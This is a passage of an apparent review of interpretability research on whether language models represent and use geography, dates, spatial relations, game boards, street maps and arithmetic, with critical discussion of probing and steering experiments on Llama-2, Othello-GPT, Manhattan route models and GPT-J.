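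Heinzerling and Inui checked how specific their edits were by also asking about other properties. Editing the birth year also shifted the death year, with a correlation of 0.68. This is partly desirable, since someone born fifty years later should also die later. But unrelated properties shifted too. In Llama-2-7B, the average correlation was 0.65 for the property they meant to edit and 0.53 for the rest. In Llama-2-13B, the averages were 0.85 and 0.58. The gap in the larger model may be smaller, because the reported spread around 0.85 is only 0.07, which is too small if the average includes the 0.55 they report for longitude.

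The smaller model may have a shared direction for small and large values, with the question determining whether those values are in years, metres or people. If so, a successful edit to a city's latitude might show only that the model has a general representation of "more", rather than a map.

The wording of the prompts also matters. In "What is the population of Akhisar?", the question comes before the name, so the activation at the name may already contain the model's upcoming answer. Gurnee and Tegmark's main probes read activations from names alone, without a question. Still, these edits shifted the model's answers the intended way for names that were not used to find the directions. Van Adrichem and colleagues' edits to verb tense are related evidence for dates.

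### Who was born first?

To state a birth year, a model only has to recall it. In *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024) tested whether models use the same kind of direction to compare two people's birth years, as in "Was Einstein born before Newton?" They also asked about years of death and the latitudes of places. They mainly used Llama 3 8B and repeated the birth-year test on Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, using the versions trained to follow instructions.

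They first removed people and places whose values the model didn't know. Even so, with the best of ten prompts, Llama correctly answered only about 75% of the comparisons of birth and death years and 56% of the comparisons of latitude. The answer was always yes or no, so 56% is close to guessing.

As before, they used partial least squares to find the directions, and five of them predicted each property with an R² above 0.8. They then added a multiple of the leading direction at the last token of the second name, leaving the first name unchanged, and measured the share of answers that changed. As a control, they added a random direction instead.

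For years of birth and death, the chosen direction changed many more answers than the random one did. The gap was narrower for latitude, and El-Shangiti and colleagues accept that the direction may not matter there. We can't conclude much from the latitude result, because the model was nearly guessing on those questions and so had no reliable comparison to disrupt. But latitude was as easy to decode as birth year, so a good probe score doesn't show that a model can use the information to answer questions.

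The edits worked only in roughly the first half of the layers. In Mistral, the effect peaked around layer 11 and disappeared around layer 16. This resembles the weekday experiments by Engels and colleagues, where changing the day no longer had an effect once attention had copied the day to the final token.

A weakness of this measure is that it counts any change of answer, even an incorrect one. Einstein was born in 1879 and Newton in 1643, so the correct answer to the question above is no. Moving Newton's birth to 1950 should change the answer to yes, while moving it to 1500 should leave it at no. An edit that merely disrupted the model could change the answer in both cases, and would then score higher than one that worked correctly. The random control makes disruption a less likely explanation, but counting only the changes that the new date requires would be a better test.

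El-Shangiti and colleagues conclude that the model first retrieves both years and then compares them. Their results fit that account, but they edited only the second person's representation and didn't locate the comparison. The model may instead use something coarser than a year, such as the information that Newton lived in an earlier era.

### Swapping one fact about a city

Adding an arbitrary amount of a direction can create an activation that no text would produce. *RAVEL*, the benchmark by Huang and colleagues, avoids this by copying a value from another real input. Its score averages how often the edited attribute takes the new value and how often the other attributes stay the same. In *MIB*, which uses country, continent and language, swapping whole activations fails this test completely because it changes all three attributes.

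In Llama-2-7B, the method that did best overall on *RAVEL* searches for a set of directions that scores well on both measures. Such a flexible search could find directions that work only for the cities used in training, so Huang and colleagues test it on cities or prompts not used in training.

These are the best-controlled experiments on real places, but they provide little evidence about whether models use an internal map. Three of the six city attributes in *RAVEL* are categories: country, continent and language. The others are latitude, longitude and time zone, but the score for cities averages all six, so a method can do well without isolating the coordinates. *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (2024) used only country and continent, for 40 cities.

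The benchmark could also improve on the evidence about dates. It covers 928 Nobel laureates, with birth year and award year as separate attributes. These years tend to rise together, as birth and death years do, so changing one without changing the other would show that a model has more than a general direction for "later".

### Space neurons and time neurons

To see whether the Llama-2 models use what they encode, Gurnee and Tegmark searched for single neurons whose input or output weights pointed in nearly the same direction as one of their probes.

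When Gurnee and Tegmark projected the activations onto these neurons' weights, the results followed the true positions or dates for every kind of place or work in the data. For one neuron in layer 19 of Llama-2-7B, the correlation with the release dates of songs, films and books was 0.77. Unlike a probe, a neuron isn't trained directly on coordinates or dates, so they consider such neurons very strong evidence that the model uses these features.

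They then gave Llama-2-7B the title and creator of a famous song, a famous film and a famous book, each followed by "was written in 19", so that the next digit would give the decade. They held the time neuron in layer 19 at a fixed value on every token and tried a range of values. In all three cases, this alone could change the predicted decade. For comparison, they did the same with nine other neurons from the layer.

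In a second experiment, they ran the model on Wikipedia articles about places and recent entertainment while setting one neuron at a time to zero. They listed the ten passages where the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct next token, rose the most.

| Neuron set to zero | Correct next tokens in the ten worst passages | Largest fall in their probability |
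|---|---|---|
| Space neuron, layer 20 | Seven climate codes, three temperatures or months | To about an eighth |
| Another space neuron, layer 20 | "Europe" five times, "Western" and "Southern" once each, three others | To about a seventh |
| Time neuron, layer 18 | Nine song or album titles, mostly from the early 1990s, and one name | To about a ninth |
| Time neuron, layer 19 | Seven titles, two dates and one name | To about a third |

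The climate codes come from the Köppen system, in which "Aw" means tropical savanna and "Am" means tropical monsoon. Latitude helps predict these codes, but in several of the passages the name of the climate appeared in words just before the code. The neuron may therefore help the model match a description to its code, which doesn't require knowing the location.

The neuron in layer 19 is the one that changed the predicted decades, but setting it to zero mostly made the model worse at predicting titles. This could still be an effect of time, because information about when a singer was active could help the model predict which album title comes next. It could equally mean that the neuron has several unrelated functions, as many neurons do.

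A few neurons are limited evidence. Llama-2-7B has about 350,000 neurons, and Gurnee and Tegmark chose these few because they resembled the probes. They list the passages where zeroing a neuron hurt the model's predictions most, but they don't give the average effect or the equivalent passages for ordinary neurons, which might also look meaningful. The nine comparison neurons in the decade test are a weak control because an arbitrarily chosen neuron may have little influence on that prompt. A better control would be neurons that affect the next digit just as strongly but don't correlate with dates.

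Gurnee and Tegmark don't expect single neurons to carry the whole representation, and describe them as a lower bound on what the model encodes. The decade test shows that one neuron can influence the date the model predicts, but not that the direction found by the probe does.

### Moving a city towards another's coordinates

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, tested the coordinate directions themselves. They used two fairly small models, GPT-Neo (1.3 billion parameters) and DeBERTa-v2 (1.5 billion), and cities from 100 countries. They trained probes to predict each city's coordinates, then used the probe to edit the activation h:

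h → h − ∂L/∂h

L is the probe's error for a chosen location, and the fraction is its gradient, which gives the direction in which the error grows fastest. Repeating the step changes the activation until the probe's estimate of the city's location is near the chosen one, and reversing the sign moves that estimate away from the chosen location.

Chen and colleagues first measured the effect on a classifier they added to the model and trained to name a city's country from the last layer's activations. The classifier became more accurate when they edited the middle layers towards a city's true coordinates, and less accurate when they edited them away from those coordinates. Random edits had no effect.

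They also moved GPT-Neo's activation for Tokyo towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires. The classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil rose, and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, but it still put Tokyo in Japan.

These results are hard to interpret because the added classifier, like a probe, can learn to read information that the model itself never uses. An edit towards the true coordinates also adds part of the answer, so accuracy may improve only because the later layers pass that information on.

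The second experiment used GPT-Neo's own predictions. The prompt gave a city and its administrative district, followed by "is located in the country of". Chen and colleagues edited the layer 12 activation at the end of the city's name.

| After 80 steps | Change in accuracy | Change in top-five accuracy | Average change in the correct country's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the true coordinates | +0.2 points | +0.4 points | +0.01 |
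| Away from the true coordinates | −50 points | −70 points | −9.25 |

Chen and colleagues take the large fall as evidence of a causal link, and suggest that the gain was tiny because the model was already doing about as well as it could. That is hard to accept as a full explanation, because accuracy fell 50 points to almost zero. It must therefore have started near 50%, which left plenty of room for improvement.

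The large fall may have a simpler cause. An edit towards a location can stop when the probe's error reaches zero, but an edit away from one has no such stopping point, so after 80 steps the activation may be unlike anything the model produces from text. A change that large could ruin the answer regardless of its direction. Checking this would require random edits of the same size, but the paper reports a random control for the added classifier and not for this experiment.

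This experiment also comes closest to answering the second question, whether more accurate coordinates make the model more successful. GPT-Neo showed a statistically reliable gain of about one correct answer in 500. Changing Tokyo's encoded location to Buenos Aires would have been a more informative test, because that change has a specific correct outcome that general damage to the model can't produce.

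Some of the probes were trained to minimise distance over the surface of the globe instead of errors in latitude and longitude. With DeBERTa, edits based on these probes raised the added classifier's accuracy by a further 2.5 points. Chen and colleagues infer that the model encodes the real geometry of the Earth, but the gain may only show that training probes on a better target yields a better direction.

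### Objects above, below and behind

A model can also represent positions that the prompt describes, as in "The cup is above the table." In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) studied such sentences in the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, using 61 objects and six relations. They looked for a three-dimensional space in which "above" and "below" are opposite directions and "above" and "left" are at right angles.

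They then asked the model where the object was and added one of these directions to the activation at the final token before its answer. An edit succeeded if the answer contained the intended relation. They ran 100 trials for each relation. The table also shows how far the two directions in each pair were from being exact opposites in layer 24, both in the full activations and after reduction to three principal components.

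| Pair | Angle from opposite, full | Angle from opposite, reduced | Steering success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above / below | 63° | 12° | 100% / 100% |
| Left / right | 15° | 5° | 100% / 79% |
| In front / behind | 84° | 6° | 62% / 5% |

Steering may work poorly on "in front of" and "behind" because their directions in the full activations aren't opposite. The angle between them is 84°, close to a right angle, so they are almost unrelated and become roughly opposite only after the reduction to three dimensions. This is more likely than Tehenan and colleagues' suggestion that "in front of" is hard to steer because it spans several tokens, since "behind" is a single word and did much worse. It isn't the whole explanation, though, because "above" and "below" are also far from opposite and steering never failed on them.

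Combined relations show a similar gap. Adding the directions for "above" and "right" should give the direction for "diagonally above and to the right". Four sums of this kind were off by an average of 6° in the reduced space and 67° in the full activations. The three-dimensional space is therefore only a small part of how the model represents these sentences.

A bigger problem is that the edit is made at the final token, when the model is about to produce the answer, so a direction for "above" may simply make the word "above" more likely. In that case, even a steering success of 100% would not be evidence that the edit changed where the model places the cup. Tehenan and colleagues could distinguish the two effects by editing the activation at "cup" and asking a question whose answer uses other words, such as which object would fall onto the other. They also compare the six relations only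 with each other. Testing random directions of equal size would show how easily the model changes its answer.

### Few tests of real geography

If a model used a map of the world, moving a city on that map should change many of the model's answers together. If Paris were moved to Warsaw's coordinates, the model's answers should place it closer to Moscow, east of Berlin and further from Madrid, but still identify it as the capital of France. This test would distinguish a map from a list of separate facts, and the unchanged answers would help rule out general damage to the model.

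Few experiments come close to this, even in 2025 and 2026. The latitude comparisons by El-Shangiti and colleagues come closest among the studies above, but the model could barely answer them before any edit. Recent studies of real geography, such as those by Radouane and colleagues and by Chu and colleagues, mostly address other questions.

Recent interventions have instead tended to use tasks with a small set of known answers. *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, steers three open models on months, weekdays and clock times. Real geography is harder to test because a capable model may have memorised the distance from Paris to Moscow, and so would not need to calculate it from coordinates. Less familiar pairs of towns would avoid this problem, but models also place such towns less accurately. Small models trained only on routes through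 a known map are easier to test because researchers control every fact the models could have memorised.

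## What do small models trained on routes and games show about using an internal map?

When a model learns only from a board game or a street network, researchers can list every position and the legal moves from each one, so they can check whether the model's activations contain an accurate map. Separately, they can change the position the activations encode and check whether the model's next move suits the new position. They also choose the training data, so they can compare models that learned the same world from different kinds of sequences.

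### A game board in the activations

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board and flip any opposing discs caught between two of their own. For *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data contained only the names of the squares played, not the rules or a picture of the board. On new games, the model's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Another version, whose training data left out every game that began with a particular one of the four possible first moves, did almost as well (0.02%), so memorised games can't explain the result.

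*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that linear probes could read the state of an Othello board with 99.6% accuracy when discs were labelled "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move. Accuracy was about 75% when they were labelled black or white. Earlier linear probes for whether each square was black, white or empty had been wrong at least 20% of the time, while a small neural network was wrong as little as 1.7% of the time, which had looked like evidence for a nonlinear code. Linear probes do worse on colour because it depends on both whose disc it is and whose turn it is, and no weighted sum of the two gives the answer.

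Both teams also edited the encoded board and compared the model's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. Without an edit, the predictions contained an average of 2.72 errors. Li and colleagues' method, which adjusts activations step by step using the nonlinear probe, reduced this to 0.12, and adding the "mine" or "yours" direction reduced it to 0.10. The model therefore uses the board it encodes, though perhaps not for every move, because Nanda and colleagues found that late in the game the legal moves were often correct at an earlier layer than the full board.

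The history of Othello-GPT shows that a low probe score can mean the researcher chose the wrong variable. More recently, *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* reported that a transformer trained on Sudoku solutions organises its activations around rows, columns and boxes instead of single cells. Latitude and longitude are also human conventions, and a language model might arrange places by some other scheme.

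### An incoherent map of Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues tested whether transformers could learn a street map from directions alone in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 one-way links, and used the start and end points of real taxi rides to generate routes. Each training sequence gave an origin, a destination and a list of moves such as "N" or "SW". One model was trained on shortest routes, another on shortest routes on maps with randomly altered street lengths, and a third on random walks. The first had 89 million parameters, and the other two had 1.5 billion each.

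All three models produced legal routes between new pairs of intersections at least 96% of the time. But predicting a legal next move can be easy without a map. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, players of a game drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A model that picks columns at random makes a legal move more than 99% of the time, because the columns are almost never full.

They therefore added a test of *compression*. If two routes end at the same intersection and have the same destination, the same continuations should be possible after both. They also forced the models off their chosen routes by replacing some moves with other legal ones.

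| Training routes | Current intersection decoded by linear probe | Compression score | Legal rides, 10% of moves replaced at random | Legal rides, 75% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 92% | 0.05 | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 100% | 74% |

Finally, Vafa and colleagues tried to draw the map that each model's routes implied. Their algorithm added false streets only when a route required them. Even the random-walk model's map contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. As a control, they randomly relabelled moves in routes from the true map, at the same rate as the model's errors. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the models were very far from recovering Manhattan's street map.

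### Reading the map from the inside

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the activations of the same random-walk model and reached a different conclusion. They defined each intersection's feature as its average activation over many visits minus the average over all intersections. At layer 18, they could identify the taxi's current intersection on new rides 99.7% of the time by comparing an activation with these averages.

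They then tested whether the model uses these features. Suppose the destination is one move north of intersection X and one move east of intersection T. They let the taxi reach X, then subtracted X's feature from the activation at layer 11 and added T's. If the model relies on the encoded position, it should now go east.

This relocation worked in at least one scene for 99.3% of the 4,202 testable intersections. That is a lenient standard, but 94.0% of the intersections passed in more than half of their scenes. In a set of 200 scenes, the model made the intended move 93% of the time with the edit, 8% of the time when the edit used the features of random intersections, and never without an edit. These controls make it unlikely that the edit worked by disrupting the model in some general way.

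A map also has to show how streets connect intersections. Beckmann and colleagues trained a probe for each direction of travel to predict which intersection a move would lead to. The probes were right 89.2% of the time for starting intersections absent from their training data. In a separate test, they inserted one intersection's feature, gave the model a move and measured which feature grew most. For 76.6% of streets, it was the feature for the correct next intersection. The second test is evidence that the model calculates where a street leads, since no probe was trained to supply the answer.

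### Coordinates and a compass

A linear probe recovered the latitude and longitude of intersections absent from its training data with an R² of 0.988 for both. On a network with random weights, the scores were 0.534 and 0.474. The random network probably scores this high because rides through an intersection tend to start and end nearby, so the intersection's average activation mixes in the vectors of its neighbours. Much like the word vectors that Barenholtz tested, these averages contain some geographic information, even though the network is untrained.

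Beckmann and colleagues say they have not shown that the model uses these coordinates. The relocation edit swaps an intersection's whole feature, which also encodes its identity and its legal moves. The coordinates can be decoded almost perfectly from the activations, but the features are arranged more by legal moves than by geography. When they sorted the features into 104 clusters, the clusters matched groups of intersections with the same legal moves fairly well (0.57, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) and matched geographic groups much less well (0.19).

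The model does use a related quantity, the direction from the taxi to its destination. Beckmann and colleagues found a plane in the activations where the angle gives this direction, and called it the goal compass. When they set the compass to a chosen direction for up to 12 moves, the taxi's overall course was typically within 18.1° of that direction.

They also removed the plane. For destinations 18 to 32 moves away, this cut the share of rides that reached the goal from 94% to 23%, while removing a random plane left it at 94%. More than 99% of moves were still legal without the compass. The model therefore uses at least two separable kinds of information, one about which moves the current intersection allows and one about which way to go.

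A compass suggests that the model compares the coordinates of the taxi and its destination, because subtracting them would give the direction. But the model could also learn directions between districts without using precise coordinates. We could test this by changing only the coordinate part of the current intersection's feature and checking whether the compass turns by the right amount. Prieto and colleagues came closer to such a test with their small city-direction network, where removing the activation directions that encode coordinates ruined its answers.

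### Why a model with a good map gets lost

Vafa and colleagues drew their map from routes between randomly chosen intersections, typically 32 moves apart, while the training routes typically had only 9 moves between origin and destination. Beckmann and colleagues call these longer rides a stress test, and the random-walk model made an illegal move on 8.5% of them. The failures cluster late in long rides. Of the stress rides that ended in an illegal move, 57% failed at least 60 moves in, with the goal still at least 20 moves away. Such states made up only 5.4% of all states in stress rides and 0.1% in ordinary rides.

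This clustering weakens Vafa and colleagues' control, which matched the model's error rate but placed the errors at random. The clustering doesn't by itself explain why the reconstructed map looked so bad.

Beckmann and colleagues trace the mistakes to interference between the features that represent intersections. The model has 1,600 numbers per activation and more than 4,500 intersections, so these features must overlap, and 90% of the variation among them lies in 244 dimensions. The current intersection's feature is normally strong enough to stand out from the others. Late in a long ride, it weakens and noise grows, so another intersection's feature can become stronger. The model may then choose a move that is legal at that intersection but not at the taxi's real position.

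Many such confusions are harmless because intersections with similar features tend to have the same legal moves. The model can also recover, since it computes its position partly from the positions it encoded over recent moves.

Overlap between similar features explains only about half of the illegal moves. In 25% of them, the strongest feature was for a wrong but related intersection, and in 24% the strongest feature was the right one but weaker features still promoted an illegal move. In another 29%, the position signal was so degraded that the strongest feature had almost nothing in common with the right one. Another 16% occurred while a signal to stop the ride was active and activations were unusually noisy.

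Repairing the position signal improved results on every test. When Beckmann and colleagues added the correct intersection's feature after each move, the share of stress rides with an illegal move fell from 8.5% to 2.7%. The success rate on rides with forced detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%, and the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69. Later layers can therefore use a clear position signal, but the gains on the last two tests were modest, so much of the model's shortfall on them remains unexplained.

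The compression test is a strict measure of a map. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes and could decode the correct shared intersection at the end of both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. A pair passes only if every move in 30 sampled continuations has a probability above 1% after the other route. With distant goals, these continuations can contain about 2,550 moves. If one move in 1,000 fell below the threshold at random, about 8% of pairs would pass. When Beckmann and colleagues kept the routes fixed and moved the goal from under 5 moves away to over 60, the compression score fell from 0.98 to 0.17.

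### Random walks and direct routes

The dispute is mainly about the random-walk model. For the models trained on shortest routes, Beckmann and colleagues' results mostly support Vafa and colleagues. The table also includes two smaller models from *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025), one of which was trained to predict its own next activation as well as the next move.

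| Model | Intersections decoded at least 90% of the time | Relocation works in most scenes | Next intersection decoded | Compass steering error | Stress rides without an illegal move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 12.7% | 14.9% | 23.5% | 25.8° | 71.7% |
| Shortest routes, altered lengths | 17.1% | 16.9% | 12.2% | 23.2° | 74.7% |
| Random walks, large | 99.6% | 94.0% | 89.2% | 18.1° | 91.5% |
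| Random walks, small | 99.7% | 88.5% | 81.9% | 17.3° | 96.7% |
| Random walks, small, predicts activations | 99.9% | 87.1% | 94.8% | 17.6° | 97.3% |

The models trained on shortest routes can track direction, but their internal maps are poor. The amount of data doesn't explain this, because the model trained with altered street lengths processed about 8.4 billion tokens, more than the large random-walk model's 4.7 billion. A direct route requires a good sense of direction and passes through each intersection in only a few ways, while a random walk approaches the same intersection from many sides. The smaller models made fewer illegal moves than the large one, although their maps were no better overall. They also processed six times as much training data, so the difference in illegal moves may have nothing to do with size.

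The low decoding scores for shortest routes are partly due to the decoding method. In a separate comparison on the shortest-route model, a trained linear probe identified the current intersection 92.3% of the time, while averaged features did so 53.9% of the time. But using the probe's directions to relocate the taxi worked in only 20.5% of scenes, compared with 35.5% for the averaged features. The directions that best predicted a value were also not the best for changing it in Heinzerling and Inui's edits to birth years.

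Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, found a similar contrast on 4×4 grids. They gave the grid points new two-letter names in every sequence, so their models had to work out each grid from the moves in the prompt instead of memorising one map. They trained one 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model to continue random walks, and another to give the shortest path between two points after receiving a walk that visited every point once.

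In the random-walk model, a linear probe recovered the coordinates of grid points with an R² of about 0.93 by layer 8. Baumgartner and colleagues tested whether the model still needed the original directions at that stage by setting the activations of all past direction words ("NORTH", "EAST" and so on) to zero at different layers. On loops of 4 to 12 moves, accuracy was near zero when they did this in early layers and 100% from layer 8 onwards. By then, the model had combined the moves into a representation that no longer depended on those activations. This representation may be the coordinates, but the experiment didn't edit them directly.

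The shortest-path model showed no such switch. Its accuracy recovered only gradually across the layers, which suggests that it kept working from the list of moves instead of first converting them to a position. Further training with random walks in the prompt improved its performance on new grids, but it still depended on the list of moves. In that training, the walks were only context and the model still had to produce shortest paths, so the difference between the two original models could come from the task as much as from the walks.

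Othello models show the same pattern. Vafa and colleagues found that a model trained on random games passed their compression test, while one trained on championship games mostly failed it. But the random dataset was also more than a hundred times larger.

### From street grids to ordinary text

These models show that next-token prediction can produce an accurate map that a transformer uses. Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) report the same for mazes in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*. However, the conditions were unusually favourable. Nearly every token in a taxi route depends on the taxi's position, so an error about position raises the loss throughout training. In ordinary text, a city's exact latitude rarely affects the next word. The random-walk model reached an R² of 0.988 for Manhattan intersections, while Llama-2-70B reached 0.359 for places across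 New York City, although the two sets of places differ.

Writers also mention famous places far more than obscure ones and usually have a purpose, so text resembles the direct routes more than the random walks. If the analogy holds, a model trained on text should represent broad directions well and exact positions less well. Llama-2's weak ordering of places within countries is consistent with this prediction, but it could have several other explanations.

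The taxi case shows that a model that gives wrong answers doesn't necessarily lack an internal map. *SpatialText* (2026) tested language models on written descriptions of rooms and found severe failures when a question required taking a person's viewpoint. It takes these errors as a sign that the models don't build internal spatial models. The random-walk model's failures led to much the same conclusion, although its map was intact. Such errors could come from a missing map, a failure to locate the viewer on it or a failure to turn that location into an answer. Inspecting a model's internals doesn't always reveal a good map, though, since the shortest-route models failed the behavioural tests and had poor maps too.

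Some studies of models trained on text also distinguish between having a structure and using it. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) found that spatial variables in reasoning tasks were only moderately decodable, with a peak R² of 0.37 to 0.40, but patching the middle layers still shifted the models' answers in the expected direction. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reports that open models often encode new patterns defined in a prompt but fail to apply them. The best proprietary reasoning models tested couldn't apply such patterns reliably either.

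Interference could be one cause, because a long prompt may weaken the signal for a particular place among the many concepts that share its directions. We could check this by adapting Beckmann and colleagues' repair experiment. When a model wrongly says that one town is west of another, we could strengthen the features for both towns without adding any information about which is farther west. If the answer improved, the model would have had usable geographic information that it failed to apply.

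## Do models calculate with their number and calendar representations?

To add or compare two numbers, a model has to combine two values, not just recall one. Researchers can look for where in the network this happens and test what the result depends on.

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) studied a simple comparison in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*. They prompted GPT-2 small with sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any two digits above 32 would be a sensible continuation. They identified a circuit, a small part of the network that carries out the task, and found that its last feed-forward blocks raise the probability of years later than the start year. Related tasks activate the same circuit, so it isn't tied to one kind of sentence. But a rough representation of size might be enough for this task, because the model only has to favour a range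 of years. Addition, which has one right answer, is more demanding.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three open models add numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% of the 10,000 possible sums right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama-3.1-8B 98.0%. After GPT-J's first layer, they found Fourier features with periods 2, 5 and 10, and a principal component that rises almost in a straight line from 0 to 99. They added a period of 100, partly on the assumption that models share our base-10 system, and described the activation for a number a as

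h(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

Kantamneni and Tegmark used linear regression to fit C, a matrix of weights with one column for each of the nine terms. A line and a single circle would make a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase, and they call the version with four circles a generalised helix.

To test whether the model relies on the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced a real activation with one computed from the helix formula. For example, we can give the model 12 + 47 and replace the activation at "12" with the helix's version of 38. If the helix contains the information the model uses to add, the model's score for 85, the sum of 38 and 47, should rise.

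The table gives this rise for GPT-J at the best layer, averaged over 100 pairs of prompts. For comparison, it includes the whole real activation, its nine leading principal components, and a polynomial with nine terms.

| Task | Whole activation | Principal components | Helix | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, whole part | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
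| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| Remainder of a ÷ 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix recovers 86% of the effect of the whole activation, compared with 37% for the polynomial. The circles without the linear term do nearly as well as the full helix, with a rise of 6.83. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order has no causal effect, so flexibility alone doesn't explain the helix's success.

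The helix does worse than the principal components on three of the tasks, and the gap is largest on multiplication. GPT-J's activations must therefore contain other information that helps with those tasks, as Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge.

### Addition by rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add with the "Clock" algorithm, which earlier researchers had found in very small transformers. Each number has an angle on each circle, and adding the angles of two numbers gives the angle of their sum. The table shows the steps for 38 + 47.

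| Period | Angle of 38 | Angle of 47 | Total, less full turns | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The sum is odd |
| 5 | 216° | 144° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 288° | 252° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 136.8° | 169.2° | 306° | It ends in 85 |

The slowest clock would be enough if it were exact, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on it, so a small error could turn 85 into 84. The faster clocks can distinguish the two because neighbouring numbers are further apart on them.

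The network doesn't have the angles themselves, only their sines and cosines, and finding those of the sum takes multiplication:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

On the clock with period 10, this gives 0.31 × (−0.31) − (−0.95) × (−0.95), which is −1 after rounding, the cosine of 180°.

Kantamneni and Tegmark traced addition through GPT-J. Each layer has several attention heads, which move information between tokens. A few heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of both numbers to the final token. Feed-forward blocks in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and blocks in layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into an answer. At some layers, the nine-term helix for the sum was a better substitute for the final token's activation than 27 principal components were.

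The calculation also uses only a small part of the network. Of GPT-J's 448 attention heads, 20 account for 84% of the combined effect of all heads. About 1% of its neurons are enough to answer 80% of the prompts when the rest are held at their average values. Replacing these neurons' real inputs with formulas built from the helix's terms preserves about three-quarters of the performance.

This is good evidence that GPT-J starts with a helix for each number and ends with a helix for the sum, but weaker evidence that it gets from one to the other by rotation. Any accurate method has to represent the sum somehow, and a model that represents numbers as helices could use a helix for the sum too. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the feed-forward blocks use the formula above, but they couldn't isolate that step. The helix for the sum also had less influence in Llama-3.1-8B than in the other two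 models, and Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that rotation may be only one of several methods working together.

### Addition by many small rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) argues that models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single method. Its evidence comes from GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3 doing addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

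The main example is 226 − 68 in Llama 3 8B. One neuron in layer 24 responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to different patterns, such as an even first number. Each of these neurons slightly raises the score of the correct answer, 158, and together they make it the highest.

Nikankin and colleagues found that about 200 neurons, or 1.5%, in each middle and late layer were enough for Llama 3 8B to do arithmetic. Roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation were specific to it. They defined several types of rule and matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one.

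To test whether the rules matter, the researchers set every neuron that followed a given rule to zero. Accuracy fell more on problems to which the rule applied than on others, but by only 29 points on average, from 95%. They attribute the limited drop to other rules that still support the right answer, and to neurons that don't respond to every problem their rule covers. In another test, they worked out which rules applied to each problem and removed neurons that followed those rules. This reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number of important neurons that followed other rules.

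They also tracked Pythia-6.9B through training, starting from the earliest saved version that was good at arithmetic. The rules developed gradually, and at every stage, removing 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy to near zero. On average, rules that survived to the end of training accounted for 79% of the rules' contribution to performance at earlier stages. The model therefore doesn't seem to have started with a different method and later replaced it.

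The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. A neuron that responds to even sums both follows a rule about even numbers and detects a wave with period 2. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that important neurons in GPT-J respond periodically to the two numbers being added and to their sum, so many of these neurons would look as if they follow rules about remainders. Nikankin and colleagues think Fourier features are only part of the mechanism.

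The main disagreement is over whether the neurons perform a single operation together. Rotation should work for every pair of numbers in its range, while a collection of rules might work well for some pairs and poorly for others. When Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 correct answers with 50 wrong ones, the wrong ones had more relevant neurons on average, but those neurons supported the correct answer slightly less. This could be because the rules work poorly for some pairs, but noise in a single mechanism could have the same effect.

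### Months and weekdays in base 10

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B works out the month six months after August by adding six and eight to get 14, then converting 14 to February. It doesn't start at August's position on a circle and move halfway round, even though rotation seems ideal for weekdays and months, which models already represent as circles.

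They tested questions about months, weekdays and hours of the day, along with ordinary addition. For each task, they searched for a small set of directions that they could swap between prompts with a predictable effect. For example, swapping in October from "six months after October" should change the answer to "two months after April" from June to December.

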